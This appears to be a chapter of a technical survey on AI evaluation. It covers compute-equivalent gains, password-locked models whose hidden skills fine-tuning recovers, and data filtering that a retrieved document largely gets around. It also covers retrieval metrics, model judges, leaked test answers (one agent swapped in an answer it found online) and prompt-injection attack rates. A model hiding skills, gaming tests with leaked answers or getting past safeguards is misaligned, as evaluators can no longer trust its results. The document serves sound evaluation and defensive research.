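Models can also build part of the harness themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote programs to read the board, predict what would happen and plan moves. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes and later added others to fight guards and track patrols. If a tester doesn't let a model run code, the model also has to work without the programs it would have written.

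### Measuring the gain in training compute

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Let f(C) be the performance of a plain model trained with compute C, and f*(C) the performance of the same model with an added technique. They find the compute C′ at which a plain model would do equally well:

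f(C′) = f*(C), and compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Most published estimates are also minimums, because the plain model used for comparison still scored lower.

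| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and corrects itself | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
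| Web browsing | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | The same |
| Retrieving similar text | Over 43 on one test of predicting text, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and express little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training improves many abilities. Gains from different techniques may also overlap, so multiplying them could overstate their combined effect.

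The estimates are for models from 2023 or earlier, and some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, have since become part of ordinary training. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that other parts of the set-up can still make a large difference.

The measure also works poorly when retrieval supplies new facts. A model couldn't learn who won an election in 2026 from any amount of extra training on text from 2025, so C′ doesn't exist for that question, even though one retrieved page would give the model the answer.

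### Skills hidden behind a password

Testers rarely know how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, addressed this problem by deliberately hiding skills and then trying to recover them. They say a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For translating French words, the prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French dictionary.

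The researchers trained models with about 7 billion weights to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would therefore see only the weak performance. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and compared the results with how well each model performed when given the password.

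Fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. The exception was explaining errors in code, where performance improved but stayed well below the level with the password.

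The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell far below their real ability. This is a problem when testing a model that is better at a task than the people or systems available to demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities used fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude, which weakens the tests' conclusions.

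Testers who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognise them. If so, they can use reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the hidden skill in coding. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model then produced almost no correct solutions to reward.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about prompting. In the multiple-choice task, the researchers trained the model to answer badly even when the prompt contained one correctly answered question. That example therefore didn't bring out the hidden skill, while fine-tuning on a few hundred correct examples restored most of it. But the researchers didn't search for better prompts. They also consider these models unsuitable for testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks. The results support using fine-tuning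 to check a low score, but they don't establish how far prompting falls short.

Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than password-locked ones, because a password is a simple switch and the researchers had first trained the models to be good at the hidden task. In a small experiment with artificial functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, though they still needed few examples.

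Greenblatt and colleagues note that evaluators who fine-tune a model to elicit its capabilities can't use the results to estimate what it would gain from tools or an agent harness. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability therefore needs both fine-tuning tests and tests with tools or a harness. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't run the fine-tuning tests.

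### A model without the knowledge but with the document

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on a dangerous subject from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models did about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data, but knew far less about the subject. On the hardest version of the subject test, which didn't show the answer options together, they did no better than chance.

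The filtered models' lack of knowledge resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues put this resistance at more than ten times that of earlier safeguards. The filter had worked by the usual standards of elicitation, because the capability stayed low even when the testers changed the weights.

Putting a relevant document in the context largely got around the filter. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of scientific papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question, while in the open-book version it also saw the summary, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book test.

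The questions were deliberately trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the open-book test mainly measured reading. It doesn't show that the models could plan or carry out anything difficult with the information. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that where a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably offers little extra help. This argument is convincing when one page contains the answer, but less so for a strong agent that can find and combine many sources faster than a person could. Tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't show how much extra help such an agent would give.

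Circuit breaking, another safeguard, trains a model so that its internal processing of the subject breaks down. Filtered models that were also trained this way resisted using the summaries, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report stronger filtering from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for keeping knowledge out of the weights, but larger models are usually also better at using a document they are given.

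Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a filtered model that gets the missing knowledge from a document doesn't possess that knowledge. A closed-book test therefore correctly shows that the weights lack it, but can underestimate what a product with a search tool can do. This dependence on documents can also be useful, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a sensitive collection only for users it trusts. The company has no such control over a downloadable model, because anyone can add their own documents.

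### When a test before release goes out of date

A company might promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain score before release. The score can rise after release even if the weights stay the same. ARC Prize's entry for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published the improved score on 29 July. The better settings already existed in that case, so a test that used the product's settings would have shown the difference. But a test before release can't include a harness that is invented later.

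Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means adding protections at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. If D is the dangerous score, S the measured score and b the buffer, the developer would act when:

S + b ≥ D

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but its scores show how hard it is to choose b. If D were 30% and the buffer were 10 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% would count as 23.3% and require no action. The two settings then raised its score to 38.3%. A buffer of 25 points would have been enough for that model, but GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points from the adapter at maximum effort. A large buffer would also restrict some models that never become dangerous.

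The people who improve a model after release may have no connection with its developer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Many of the techniques they studied required less than 1% of a model's original training compute, so far more people can extend a frontier model than can train one.

European rules on modified models depend more on the training compute used than on the effect of the change. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Prompts, retrieval and a new harness use no training compute, and the most compute-intensive technique in Davidson and colleagues' survey used only about 10% of the original amount. A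 company could therefore greatly increase what a model can do without taking on a model provider's duties, although the EU's AI Act may still regulate the finished product.

That leaves most of the responsibility for anticipating such gains with the original developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to test with strong elicitation, including tools and fine-tuning, so that they don't underestimate a model. This improves the first test, but someone still has to repeat it when better tools appear. If a later test of a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards. But a developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs a larger buffer from the start, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

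## Testing systems that search, and testing them under attack

An overall accuracy score can't show whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it, so testers need to measure the search, the use of the documents and the answer separately. Mishra and colleagues argue that tests of agents should also assess the whole sequence of searches and reasoning steps, since an agent can go wrong at any step.

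### Recall, faithfulness and correctness

Recall at k measures the search. If E is the set of documents relevant to a question and Tₖ is the set of the top k results, then:

recall at k = |E ∩ Tₖ| / |E|

A search that returns two of the four relevant documents in its first five results has a recall at 5 of 50%. For an agent that searches repeatedly, testers can calculate recall over everything it retrieved during the run.

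Faithfulness measures whether the documents support the answer. One common version splits the answer into separate claims:

faithfulness = (claims that the retrieved documents support) / (all claims in the answer)

Answer correctness is how well an answer matches a reference answer. A model can be faithful but wrong if it repeats a false document, or correct but unfaithful if it ignores the document and answers from its weights.

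*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 difficult questions using a fixed collection of web documents, where people had labelled the evidence for each answer. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 used the same embedding search, their scores differed by only six questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.4% | 36.1% |
| Share of the labelled evidence retrieved | 36.9% | 50.8% |
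| Share of the labelled evidence cited | 28.2% | 42.6% |
| Share of citations that were labelled evidence | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Calibration error (gap between stated confidence and accuracy) | 55% | 13% |

Opus 4 found far more of the evidence than GPT-4.1 but got hardly any more answers right, so it probably had more trouble using what it found. GPT-4.1 mostly had trouble finding the evidence. When the researchers put all the labelled evidence in its context, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. But that test also removed the irrelevant documents, so better search alone might not achieve as much. Stated confidence was much more informative for Opus 4 (last row), which matters to anyone who relies on it.

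Recall can also be a poor guide to how well an agent answers. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tested agents on a collection of 553 million documents. On 68 questions that involve combining many facts, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 10.6% of the relevant documents and answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. The small model Qwen 3.5 9B retrieved 18.6% and answered 57.4% correctly. Many documents in a collection this large repeat the same fact, and an agent needs only one of them. GPT-6.1 Sol also needed search less, since it answered 86.8% of these questions correctly without tools.

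### What the model already knew

A search test should therefore include a closed-book run, in which the model answers without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% with tools and 44.5% without, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8% with tools and 20.4% without, a gain of 49.4 points. A company whose private files neither model has seen should give the gain more weight than the total. But the gain can understate a model's search ability, because the model might also have found some of the answers it already knew through search.

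The study also removed the evidence from a fixed collection and let the agents search what was left. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, far below its score with no tools. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But some of the fall could reflect good behaviour, since an agent that declines to answer without evidence gets no credit.

The researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, to reduce how much models could rely on memory. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both tests, so the drop probably isn't due to harder questions. The test will become less useful as developers train new models on later text.

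### Models as judges

Software can check a multiple-choice answer, but longer answers usually need a person or another model to judge them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Claude Opus 4.7 to ignore any disclaimers and judge whether each response conveyed the specific content of a reference answer. On a sample of 100 responses, its verdicts matched one person's 95% of the time and another's 96%, while the two people agreed with each other 97% of the time.

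They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether a model had refused for safety, for lack of information or for some other reason. It agreed with the people 84–85% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 92% of the time. Most disagreements concerned responses that opened with an apology and then gave the information anyway. The people didn't count these as refusals, but the judge's instructions gave it no option to say that a response wasn't a refusal.

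Three smaller models judged whether responses were harmful: LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. To compare them, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. The two pairs that included ShieldGemma had 0.47 and 0.48. Adding the accuracy verdicts as a fourth judge gave a Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two judges, of 0.56.

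A kappa of 0.47 can go with high raw agreement. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of the responses and ShieldGemma 16.9%, so by chance they would agree on:

0.141 × 0.169 + 0.859 × 0.831 ≈ 74%

A kappa of 0.47 then corresponds to agreement on about 86% of responses, but neither judge flagged most of these. The same figures imply that both judges flagged about 9% of all responses and only one flagged another 14%, so they disagreed more often than they agreed when at least one of them saw harm.

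The judges applied partly different criteria. ShieldGemma's policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and it flagged only 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while the other two judges flagged 15% and 16%. It flagged 33% of the responses about chemical weapons, while the others flagged 16% and 19%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of the three judges flagged it. The differences between their test conditions were broadly similar whichever judge they used, so a single judge may be good enough for comparing two set-ups. Comparing harm rates between studies is much less reliable if the judges differ.

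### Finding the answers online

An agent with web access may find the test itself, including the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They checked the pages that three Perplexity agents retrieved during three tests for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data sets. The agents retrieved copies for about 3.4% of the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of the questions in SimpleQA and 2–4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the copy.

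Comparing these questions with the others isn't a fair test, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Han and colleagues therefore reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. A 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions changes the overall score by only half a point. But the researchers searched only for Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name, so they missed copies elsewhere. The 3.4% rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its data previews.

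Leaks are more common for older tests that many sites have copied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from medical entrance exams. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA. But the researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4%, since the agents could often answer correctly without them. The 4% figure comes from a set of only 149 questions, so it represents about six answers.

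Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can correct for leaks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had another Claude model review every transcript for signs of a leak, and checked the flagged ones by hand. In March 2026, an improved check of the BrowseComp runs found 11 more "unintended solutions" by a team of agents. Anthropic blocked more sites and reran those questions. The agents got eight of the 11 right, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

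For the single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without running them again. This may be slightly too strict, because the agent might have succeeded even if it hadn't found a leaked answer.

Preventing leaks is hard. Many test authors include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers remove the test from training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the string cut out. Restricting downloads doesn't stop an authorised user from posting a copy either.

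### Searching a fixed collection

A fixed collection avoids most of these problems, because the tester decides what it contains. It also stays the same between runs, unlike web pages and search rankings, so researchers can replace one component at a time. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 keyword search and 70.1% with embedding search, and it made slightly fewer searches with embedding search.

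Using a collection built for a test makes the search less realistic. Chen and colleagues built their collection of 100,195 documents from the evidence for the questions and from web pages that looked relevant but weren't evidence. When they added educational web pages to bring it to 9.8 million documents, the embedding model's recall at 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. They call this a tenfold expansion, but it is nearly a hundredfold.

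They conclude that the small collection is adequate because the systems ranked in the same order on both collections, but the gaps between their scores changed. With Qwen3-32B, embedding search led BM25 by 6.9 points on the small collection and 1.7 points on the large one. They also ran this comparison with only two weak agents, which answered at most about 10% of the questions correctly.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues instead used a collection assembled without regard to the questions. They kept only questions whose facts they could all support from it, which left 80 from *BrowseComp-Plus*, 43 of them modified. Agents searched for this support with BM25, so the remaining questions probably favour keyword search. The larger collection still can't reproduce a commercial search engine's rankings, pages that change, or people who write pages to manipulate the results. *CORE*, a November 2026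 study of search agents, used the original small collection, a Wikipedia version and a 553-million-document version, which is a reasonable way to check whether a result depends on the collection.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A security test can use a fixed list of attacks or let attackers adapt to the system. A fixed list is easy to run on every new version and shows whether an old weakness has returned. But developers can train on the list, and attacks that work on one model may fail on another. After the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL but did not transfer to any closed model. A tester who used only those attacks could wrongly conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was immune, although participants in the same competition succeeded against it in 8.5% of their attempts.

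In an adaptive test, attackers can study the defence and revise their attacks after each failure. This gives better evidence than a fixed list of attacks of how the defence would perform against a determined attacker, but the result depends on the attackers' skill and time, so other researchers can't easily repeat it. A fixed list is useful for comparing versions of a product, but anyone who claims that a defence works needs evidence from an adaptive test.

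The success rate also depends on what counts as a success and as an attempt. Without the competition's concealment requirement, Gemini's rate would have been nearly twice as high. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Someone who compared a per-attempt rate from one study with a per-submission rate from another could wrongly conclude that one model was four times as vulnerable as the other.

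Attackers who know more usually succeed more often. The participants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. However, the organisers hid the models' names, whereas an attacker who targets a known product can prepare for its model. Settings also matter, and ten of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ran with reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on.

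### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
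| 8.5%, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The formula can also help compare results reported in different ways. In Gray Swan's later test, attacks on GPT-6 Astra had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, much closer to Opus 4.5's rate than to Gemini's. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks.

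Competition data don't satisfy the assumption of independence. Participants reused attacks that had worked, and some people and scenarios produced far more successes than others. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is 0.5%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeed at least once with a probability of only:

0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

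The formula gives 39%. Real results show the same effect. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be virtually certain, but the actual rate was 78.6%. The formula can also give too low an estimate, because an attacker who learns from failures may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

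An attack can fail every time in a test and still have a success rate above zero. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a 3% rate would produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within 23 attempts.

### What a test report should state

Other people can use a result only if they know how the testers got it.

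| What to state | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning settings | In Chen and colleagues' test, the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 13% at low reasoning effort and 35% at high effort. |
| Prompts | Chen and colleagues changed BrowseComp's standard prompt to tell models to use the search tool and cite their sources. |
| Tools and their limits | A tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%. Without it, the model saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. |
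| Collection, or the sites blocked | Anthropic's system card includes the list of sites it blocked for Humanity's Last Exam. |
| Date | Han and colleagues asked for the removal of several leaked copies, so a later run of the same test may find fewer. |
| Number of attempts, and what counts as one | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran each model once per condition, so they couldn't estimate how much scores vary between runs. |
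| Judge, its instructions and its agreement with people | Opus 4.7 returned no verdict on 5% of the responses in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the researchers counted these as inaccurate. |

Wang and colleagues also recommend giving auditors access to the agent's searches and the pages it visited. Complete records let others find leaks that the original testers missed. But Han and colleagues warn that publishing these records can put the test's answers online. If others will use the test again, it may be better to share the records only with auditors.
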